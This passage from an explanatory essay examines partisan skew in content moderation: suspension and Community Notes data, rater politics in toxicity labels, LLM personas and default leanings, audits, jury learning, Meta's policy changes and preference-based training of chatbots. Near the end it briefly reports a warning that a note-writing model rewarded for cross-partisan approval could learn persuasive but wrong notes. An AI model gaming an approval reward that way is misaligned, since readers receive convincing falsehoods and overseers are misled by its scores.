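The Republican-only panels are the most persuasive part of the study, because their result can't be due to left-wing raters. Conservatives also linked to low-quality sites more often in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023. The difference is larger still among US politicians. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that 11.3% of Republicans' links went to untrustworthy sites from 2020 to 2022, compared with 0.3% of Democrats'.

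A neutral policy against misinformation could therefore have produced more suspensions of Trump supporters. The researchers couldn't tell whether Twitter's policy was neutral, because they could see that an account was suspended but not why. They estimated that the pro-Trump accounts were more likely to be bots, so Twitter may have suspended some of them for spam. The period also included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Twitter may have suspended others over violence. Detecting unequal errors would require comparing accounts that behaved alike to see whether Twitter suspended more of the pro-Trump ones. Mosleh acknowledges that the analysis doesn't rule out bias.

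### Who gets a Community Note

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used X's Community Notes to look for a partisan difference that professional raters couldn't have caused. They analysed 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 and inferred each poster's party, mainly from the accounts that person followed.

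| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that X published | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Number of published notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many published notes as posts by Democrats. The imbalance was greatest for health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with published notes, and smallest for the economy, at 64%. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394, so the imbalance was not simply due to Republicans posting more.

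Renault and colleagues conclude that the political makeup of the contributors can't explain why Republicans' posts receive more notes than Democrats' posts. Contributors tend to challenge the other side, so an overrepresentation of Democrats could produce such an imbalance among proposed notes. If it did, the bridging algorithm should reduce the imbalance among published notes, because it discounts one-sided support. Instead, the Republican share rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of published ones.

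This is a good argument against partisan rating, but contributors also choose which posts to note. Suppose each party writes 1,000 misleading posts, and contributors examine 700 by Republicans and 300 by Democrats. If both sides agree on every note, Republicans' posts will have 2.3 times as many published notes, even though both parties wrote the same number of misleading posts. The bridging algorithm can't correct for posts that nobody examined.

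Notes on Republicans' posts also succeeded more often, which uneven attention alone wouldn't explain. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the topic and for the poster's followers, verified status and number of posts. But a note's success also depends on the note itself. If Republican contributors more often disputed opinions or cited weaker sources, their notes would fail more often even when the posts were just as misleading.

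Deletions are another possible cause. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar difference in the United States, where 12.9% of right-leaning users' annotated posts had a published note, compared with 8.3% of left-leaning users'. They counted only posts still online and warn that left-leaning users may be quicker to delete a post once a note appears. For deletions to explain the whole difference, left-leaning users would have to delete about two in five of their noted posts while right-leaning users deleted none. That would be a big difference in behaviour, so deletions probably explain only part of the gap. Deletions could also affect the other study if its researchers couldn't match deleted posts to their authors.

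AI fact-checkers on X produce the same pattern. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected almost 1.7 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity. Both systems rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, although Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company and its users leaned Republican. But the same selection problem applies, because users of both parties also asked more often about Republicans' posts. Although the two systems showed the same partisan pattern overall, they agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated.

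### A different rule can reverse the gap

These studies all concern misinformation. A site that acts on toxicity instead might flag liberals more. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, examined how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. A standard classifier rated the messages liberals shared as more toxic than those conservatives shared. Some of this difference may come from the classifier's errors, but a platform that relied on its scores would have hidden more of what liberals shared.

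People also disagree along party lines about what deserves a penalty. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports a survey of 3,057 people. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they would mute, block or unfollow someone for posting false, nasty or racist content, while Republicans were more likely to say they would do so for "woke" content. A platform that prohibits falsehoods and slurs but allows "woke" posts therefore enforces preferences more common among Democrats.

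The rule may still be justified. A ban on death threats would affect one party more if its supporters made more threats, but few people would call the ban unfair for that reason. Supporters of a rule have to defend it by the harm it prevents, not by its error rates.

### Whose judgment the labels contain

A filter can also pick up a skew from the people who label its training data. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their politics and beliefs. Five posts contained anti-Black remarks, five used African-American English and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone.

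The more conservative the raters were, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1) and the more offensive they found the swearing, though this second link was weaker (0.17). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives gave posts in African-American English higher scores for both offensiveness and racism. Replacing liberal raters with conservative ones would therefore probably make a filter remove more swearing and more posts in African-American English, but fewer racist remarks.

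The political mix of raters can determine whether a site hides a post, even if every rater is careful. Suppose 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives would call a certain post toxic. If the post's label is the share of raters who call it toxic, a pool of eight liberals and two conservatives would give it 0.72 on average, and an evenly split pool would give it 0.60. A site that hides posts labeled above 0.7 would hide this one only if it used the first pool.

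In a pilot analysis, Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, Perspective is hard to describe as simply left-wing. The filter's known errors with dialect and identity terms are also hard to classify as left- or right-wing.

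Language models may depend less on any one group of raters. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested three models on four datasets and found that demographic differences were not the main reason a model agreed with some annotators more than others. The best predictor was how much the annotators disagreed with each other. When annotators disagree about a post, any label a model gives will differ from some of theirs, and in these tests the models' labels did not consistently match those of the same group.

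### Giving a model a political persona

Instructions can create political skew in a model that otherwise has little. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues had six open models answer a political questionnaire while playing thousands of invented characters. They then had each model classify hateful content while playing the characters whose answers had been most extreme for that model.

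Personas barely changed overall accuracy. On general hate speech, Qwen 2.5 32B was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one. Personas would seem harmless to an editor who checked only this figure.

The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows how many of these posts Llama 3.1 70B caught with each kind of persona:

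| Group attacked | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% |

With either persona, the model was better at catching attacks on its assigned side. Qwen 2.5 32B did the same. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B caught more attacks on every group when it had a left-wing persona, so its skew was a difference in overall strictness between personas. Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models are more partisan because they imitate the persona better, though they tested too few models to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between the models.

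All of the political posts were hateful, so this test could measure how often the model missed hateful posts but not how often it wrongly flagged acceptable ones. A news site is also unlikely to tell its moderation model to be an extremist. But an editor might describe the site as "a progressive community" or "a home for conservative readers" to give the model context, and the experiment is a good reason to test whether such a phrase changes who gets protection.

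### Models without a persona

Many studies find that language models lean left when they answer survey questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found this in all six models it tested. On questions that strongly divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 75% to 82% of the time. But the models' answers moved to the right when the question seemed to come from a conservative Republican. Because survey answers depend partly on who appears to be asking, they are a poor guide to which comments a model would remove.

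In a more direct test, *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose the top ten of 100 real posts, thousands of times, with different posts and instructions. For posts from X, the researchers also estimated each author's politics, but the models saw only the text. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the available posts, and their share of the selected posts was 9 percentage points higher. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4% of the available posts, and their share of the selected posts was 4.2 points lower, though still larger than the left-leaning share.

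The wording of the request strongly affected the skew. The advantage for left-leaning authors was largest when the models had to pick controversial posts, and it almost disappeared when they had to pick posts likely to be popular. A bare instruction to "rank these posts" also produced one of the strongest skews, so leaving out a goal doesn't make a ranking neutral.

Pagan and colleagues did not compare left-wing and right-wing posts that were otherwise alike. The models tended to rank posts about news and social issues above posts about daily life, and to favour longer words. If left-leaning authors in this collection wrote more about the news, their posts could have ranked higher without their politics having any direct effect. The researchers' analysis supports an indirect explanation of this kind. Some authors still lose visibility, but the remedy may be to change which features of a post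 raise its rank.

Changing only the party a statement is attributed to isolates a model's reaction to that party. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) used this method with Austrian parties, having models label statements as positive, neutral or negative. Adding the Green Party's name made a "positive" label 45.6 percentage points more likely, compared with 22 points in earlier research with human coders. The far-right Freedom Party's name made the models' labels more negative. These models are now old and were judging sentiment, so the size of the effect may not apply to a current model that moderates comments. The simplest precaution is to leave the writer's party and profile out of the prompt, unless the moderation rule requires them.

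Other tests found no skew from the choice of model. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to measure partisanship in news broadcasts, then repeated the work with Grok, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models. The results showed the same asymmetry between left-leaning and right-leaning stations with every model, despite reported differences in the models' politics. The models also agreed with human labels about equally well. The models could share a bias and, according to the paper, its human labellers could share it too. But switching to a model with a reputation for the opposite politics wouldn't necessarily change a site's results.

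Ranking posts, judging sentiment and measuring partisanship are different from deciding what to remove. None of these audits measured whether a current model wrongly removes one party's comments more often than the other's, which is what the news site's readers would most want to know.

### Human moderators as the comparison

A biased model may still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) estimated the political leanings of 1.2 million Reddit users and examined which comments moderators removed. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. The study covered more than a hundred independent communities (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*). Reddit leans left on average, but Huang says the bias is "not limited to any one side".

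People who enter a hostile forum may also be ruder there, which could give moderators good reason to remove more of their comments. In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018) used a debate group on Ravelry, a website for knitters, to develop a measure of moderator bias that accounts for each user's posting behaviour. With this measure, a moderator who removes a rude user's comments doesn't look biased merely because that user is on the other side.

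Experiments avoid the problem by controlling what the comments say. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, people with views on issues such as abortion or gun rights moderated comments on what they believed was an online forum. They removed more comments that opposed their cause than comments that supported it, even when the opposing comments were courteous. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* reports that people whose identity was closely tied to the cause removed almost 30% of opposing comments and about 16% of supporting ones. People with weaker ties to the cause removed about 20% of each.

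Volunteers who moderate a political forum probably care about politics more than most people, so they may resemble the strongly attached group. The news site should therefore compare its filter with its two editors on the same comments, with the commenters' names hidden from the filter and the editors.

### An audit that separates the three claims

The editors can begin with pairs of comments that differ only in the side they name, such as "You Democrats never listen" and "You Republicans never listen". They should send each pair through the same prompt and threshold that the site uses for real comments. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) offers a template. It tests four current models with a collection that includes 421 sentence patterns, each repeated for seven groups such as women, Muslims and immigrants. The correct label for a pattern is the same for every group, so if a model's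 verdict changes with the group, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested whether AI fact-checkers give more suspicious verdicts on a claim when the person posting it has a lower-status job. It used two safeguards that would also work in a test of political parties. The first was to vary irrelevant details, such as the poster's star sign, to measure how much verdicts move for no good reason. The second was to add a detail that should matter, a record of two earlier false posts. None of the seven commercial models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, gave more suspicious verdicts for people in lower-status jobs. All seven responded to the record of false posts, so they had not ignored the profile altogether.

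Matched pairs can't detect mistakes caused by differences in how the two sides write. If one side uses more sarcasm, for example, a filter that misclassifies sarcasm will treat that side worse but still give both comments in each pair the same verdict. The editors therefore also need a random sample of real comments from both sides, including comments the filter didn't flag. A panel with equal numbers from each side should judge them by the site's written rule, without seeing the filter's verdicts. The editors can then calculate the false positive rate and the share of breaches missed for each side.

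The sample has to be fairly large. If the true false positive rates are 2.6% and 1%, as in the example at the start, 300 acceptable comments per side would produce about eight wrongful flags for one side and three for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per side, the editors would expect 26 and 10, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates would run from about 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. Misses are harder to measure because breaches may be rare. If only 2% of comments break the rule, 1,000 random comments contain about 20 breaches, so the editors would need many more labels to compare how often the filter misses breaches from each side.

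The editors should also use the panel's disagreements by calculating the error rates three times, first with the whole panel's labels and then with each side's labels alone. If the filter treats side A worse under all three sets of labels, it probably makes more mistakes about side A. If it does so only under side A's labels, the two sides understand the rule differently, and retraining the filter would mean choosing between their interpretations.

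The editors need to judge the rule itself separately. Before showing any results, they could ask people on both sides whether they would accept its wording if they didn't know whom it would affect. They could then apply alternative wordings to the same comments and see which verdicts change. This can reveal a skew in wording that seems neutral. For example, the editors' rule allows harsh criticism of what someone has done. In the clinic dispute, the side that wanted the closure won, so the writer of the dialysis comment can attack the vote that closed the clinic. A reader who supported the closure has no comparable action to attack, and can only criticise what the other side wants or why it wants it. A model that followed the rule exactly might keep "Shame on you for closing it" and remove "Shame on you for wanting everyone else to pay". Allowing harsh criticism of "what someone has done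 or proposes" would treat the two comments alike.

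## Ways to specify an objective that people disagree about

An audit can show that readers understand a rule differently, but the editors still need one verdict on each comment. Suppose 30% of the readers who wanted to keep the clinic (group P) and 80% of those who wanted it closed (group Q) call the dialysis comment toxic. More training can't make a filter right for both groups, so somebody has to decide how to combine their judgments.

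### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers usually have several people label each comment and keep the majority's answer. Suppose 30% of group P and 80% of everyone else would call a comment toxic. If 80% of the raters come from P, on average 40% of all raters will call it toxic (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80). The majority's answer is "not toxic", and the stored label doesn't show that the vote was fairly close. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that this practice makes filters look better than they are. On one toxicity task, a classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers counted the labels of people outside the majority.

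A label distribution, such as the shares of raters that Jigsaw used to train Perspective, records that 40% of raters objected to the dialysis comment. With a threshold of 0.5, the comment stays up. If 40% of each group had objected, the score would also be 0.40, and changing the mix of raters would not affect it. Here the groups differ, so a pool with equal numbers from P and Q would give 0.55, and the site would remove the comment. It would do the same for any pool in which Q makes up more than 40% of the raters.

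Gordon and colleagues' jury learning method lets the operator choose the mix of raters after the labels have been collected. The model learns from each rater's past labels and from characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The operator then allocates twelve jury seats, for example six to group P and six to group Q. The software fills the seats with raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with other raters who fit the same description, so the verdict depends less on which raters are drawn.

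| Method | What goes in | Result for the dialysis comment | What somebody still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Labels from a pool that is 80% P | "Not toxic" | The raters |
| Label distribution | The same labels | 0.40 | The raters and the threshold |
| Jury learning | Each rater's labels and characteristics | 0.55 with an even jury | The seats and the threshold |

The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. With ten seats for P and two for Q, the dialysis comment scores 0.38. Giving three of P's seats to Q raises the score to 0.51. This shows an editor that the verdict depends heavily on the jury.

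Gordon and colleagues tested how well jury learning predicts individual raters' answers, using 5,000 comments that people had rated from 0 to 4. Its average error was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When the researchers gave the model only each rater's group memberships, the error was 0.81, so members of the same group must differ considerably in how they rate.

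An error of 0.61 on this scale is still large for one juror, though errors partly cancel across a jury. The operator is also limited to seating the kinds of people who labelled the data. The test set had 11,262 raters, but only 54 were conservative Hispanic men.

Jury learning makes the choice of judges visible without justifying it. An editor who wanted to remove the dialysis comment could give Q more seats. Gordon and colleagues present the method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". They also suggest changing the jury with the subject, such as by seating more women when a comment may be misogynistic. The news site could reserve seats for dialysis patients, but supporters of the closure might reply that taxpayers deserve seats too. Justified representation avoids part of this dispute because a list of comments can include several groups' favourites, whereas a decision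 about removing a comment has only two outcomes.

### Who sets the target

Companies make most of these choices now. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's updated recipe for Meta* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as wanting to drop restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender that were "just out of touch with mainstream discourse". Meta also changed the concept behind the rules, replacing "hate speech" with "hateful conduct" and deleting a statement that such speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" (Schneide, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*).

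Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content remained largely unchanged for most problem areas. Engadget covered the exceptions in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The digital-rights group SMEX objects that a company will make fewer wrongful removals if it looks for fewer minor violations, so the drop in mistakes doesn't show that the platform became safer.

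The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and the six months after the change. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

Both could be right, because comments aimed at 100 politicians are a tiny part of Facebook, and threats against them could quadruple without noticeably changing the overall figure. Meta also counts hateful conduct by its current definition, so its count excludes remarks that it newly permits. The campaign group's comparison can't isolate the effect of the new rules either, because the first six months included a presidential election and the next six a change of government.

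By the middle of 2026, about 91% of Meta's enforcement actions on Facebook were correct under Meta's own rules, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The figure doesn't measure whether people accept those rules. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board objects that Meta announced changes to its policies "hastily" and published nothing about whether it had first checked their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess those effects, particularly on LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and countries outside the West, and to report on its progress every six months.

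Communities can choose targets that suit their purpose, as AskHistorians does when it removes harmless jokes. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 community moderators, mostly from Discord, to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. Compared with the original dataset's raters, 74% of whom were White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the filter's classifications. Most of the moderators wanted a diverse jury, and many added seats for groups that the sample comments attacked.

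The experiment shows that people who run communities would choose different judges from those in a typical dataset. It doesn't show that their members would agree, since none were consulted. Moderators can also favour their own side, as the research on Reddit found, and some moderators care more about norm repair than about anything a jury could see in a single comment. Another objection is that outsiders have no say. A community may be content with its rules while its members use them to abuse people outside it.

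Each reader could also set a personal target. YouTube already lets channel owners describe the comments they want to find and hide, and Bluesky users can choose among feeds. Jury learning could make personal filters more accurate, because it predicts individual ratings, but so far it has done this only for people who had already labelled comments. A personal filter works well for swearing but badly for threats, because hiding a threat from its target doesn't stop other people from reading it or acting on it. Readers on the news site would also see different versions of the same thread, and some might answer a comment that others can't see.

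An assembly of the public could write rules for everyone. Ovadya and Thorburn describe mini-publics, in which organisers choose a representative group by lot and impartial facilitators guide its discussion. Ireland has used them for abortion law and France for climate policy. Taiwan's Polis consultations are open to more people but don't select them by lot. These cases show that the public can deliberate on contested rules, but not how well this would work for moderation. On a smaller scale, Gordon and colleagues cite research in which juries of platform members made moderation decisions seem more legitimate.

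The main difficulty is that an assembly meets for only a few days, so it can't make the decisions a filter has to make every second. Its members might agree to remove comments that "demean" people, but whoever at the company chooses the model, writes the prompt and sets the threshold would then decide much of what "demean" means. The assembly could reduce this power by also ruling on a few hundred real comments, and the company would have to test the filter against those rulings.

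### When the target is also the judge

Whoever sets the target also needs an independent way to check whether a system meets it. Language model developers often lacked one because they used Perspective both to set the target and to check whether their models met it. Of the 241 papers Hartmann and colleagues found, 29 used Perspective to filter training text for language models and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also trained new classifiers on its scores, then tested those classifiers against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled.

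Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts in African-American English and 2% of other harmless texts. A developer who deletes everything it flags will remove harmless texts in the dialect at five times the rate of other harmless texts. The developer then uses the same filter to compare two models that never write anything offensive. One uses the dialect in half of its answers, and the other never does. The filter flags 6% of the first model's answers and 2% of the second's, so the developer concludes that the model that avoids the dialect is safer.

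The filter's misses cause the opposite problem. If it misses veiled hatred, that text stays in the training data, and the filter misses the same kind of hatred in the model's output. Better scores can't reveal either error. People who speak the dialect could find wrongly removed text by reading a sample of what the filter removed, and members of the targeted groups could find the missed hatred by reading what it kept.

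A similar problem could arise at Meta, which uses AI to enforce its rules. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company announced that it is also using AI to help measure how much violating content remains, and that its next reports will reflect this. If both systems miss the same coded insult, Meta will neither remove nor count it. The reports could still be reliable if people regularly label a random sample without seeing the AI's decisions.

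### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective in research. Five concern how the tool works and five concern who runs it.

| Group | Requirement | What it demands | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, and give every version a fixed name | Any measurement |
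| Technical | Validity | State what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where that stops | Any measurement |
| Technical | Contextuality | Take account of who is speaking, who the target is, and what came before | Abusive language |
| Technical | Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how much people agree | Disputed concepts |
| Technical | Multilinguality | Test each language and report it separately | Any measurement |
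| Governance | Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one company, and separate from what it evaluates | Any measurement |
| Governance | Transparency | Open the model, training data and rater instructions to outside audit | Any measurement |
| Governance | Legitimacy | Define the concept with the communities it affects, and preserve their disagreements | Disputed concepts |
| Governance | Accountability | Have outsiders audit the tool continuously, and publish what they find and what changes | Any measurement |
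| Governance | Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service by leaving | Any measurement |

The last column follows Hartmann and colleagues' classification. By their account, nine of the ten would apply to a measure of "constructive" or any other concept that depends on values. The tenth, contextuality, arguably applies too, because a comment can be constructive as an answer to one question and irrelevant to another.

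Two requirements, uncertainty and legitimacy, deal directly with disagreement. For the dialysis comment, uncertainty requires a score such as 0.40, which shows that raters disagree. Legitimacy also requires a record of who disagrees, here 30% of P and 80% of Q, but it doesn't require the two groups to reach a consensus.

No available classifier meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation endpoint without changing the endpoint's name, so researchers who use it could see their scores shift after an update, as happened with Perspective. People who use guard models seldom keep careful records of which prompt produced which result.

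Other organisations already meet some of the requirements. EleutherAI, which maintains a widely used program for testing language models, gives each test a version number and records every change that would affect results. Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began at Meta, moved to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022 instead of shutting down. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and rater instructions, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it.

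Some of the requirements reduce privacy. A tool that considers the speaker and the target needs personal data about them, and publishing raters' characteristics could reveal who they are. Funding is also unsolved, because research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance. The requirements come from the failures of one product, and nobody has built a successor to test them. They would help people find out what a tool measures and argue about it, but a tool could meet all ten and still use a definition that many of its users reject.

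### Preferences in the training of AI models

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train models on people's preferences. Typically, a model writes a few answers, a person picks the best one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. Even if the group of raters is perfectly representative, they can choose only from the answers they are shown.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers written to reflect different values. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about a loss might want an answer that draws on their faith or a secular one. They scored these preferences on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. Preferences varied widely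 within every country. The 21 language models they tested gave mostly secular, self-expressive answers in English, and the range of those answers covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained one with traditional values. When they instead asked the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", 60% did. Answers from one model with this instruction also worked better for training models on varied preferences than independent answers from all 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

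The 41% figure depends on a GPT-4o judge, which matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. The figure also covers only two kinds of difference in values, and newer models may vary more. The dataset records different preferences but not how a model should combine them. A developer could give each user a different style of answer, follow the majority, or look for answers that people with different values all accept.

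Bridging is one way to find such answers. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training a model to write notes using a simulated jury like the one that selects Supernotes. The reward would be the note intercept calculated from the jury's predicted ratings. In the simplified two-sided example, a draft with predicted approval of 90% on one side and 50% on the other would earn 0.2, and one with 80% on both sides would earn 0.3, so the model would learn to write notes like the second.

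Li and colleagues warn that such a model might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or settle into a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding new approaches and want people to keep rating every note.

X has since trained a version of its Grok model on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI writer that includes this model produced 41% of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of the notes X showed as helpful, while taking up only 22% of contributors' ratings. People still did all the rating, but the developers both trained the system for helpfulness and used helpfulness to measure its success. Their figures don't measure whether the notes were accurate.

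Training for approval may also change which posts get checked. Before writing a note, the system predicts whether the post will end up with one rated helpful, and it skips about 83% of posts in the largest stream of candidates. It also deletes its own notes if early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it probably also steers the system away from false claims that one side firmly believes, on which notes rarely succeed.

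Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, apply bridging to chatbots' answers about politics. They define a neutral answer by two conditions. No other answer may please one side more without pleasing the other less, and among the answers that pass this test, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They call this maximum equal approval. To test it, they had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues. These are the average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

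| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, with a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, without special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, without special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides gave Grok almost equal scores, but both preferred GPT's two-paragraph answer, so equal approval alone isn't enough. GPT's answer met the definition on 60% of the issues, more than any other answer. On average, each side's approval of it was only 0.06 lower than for an answer that argued that side's case.

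The loss was much greater on some issues. Conservatives' approval of answers about abortion fell by 26%, which Stray and colleagues attribute to people disapproving of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". That person rejects the goal of representing both sides, so a better-balanced answer wouldn't help.

To use maximum equal approval, someone also has to decide what the sides are and how much each counts. Stray and colleagues divided people by their answer to one survey question per issue and gave both sides equal weight, though they note that a developer could weight the sides by size instead. They also limited the test to questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. In the clinic dispute, a reader who asks a chatbot whether the closure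 is safe is asking both a factual question (how long an ambulance takes) and a question about values (whether 22 minutes is acceptable).
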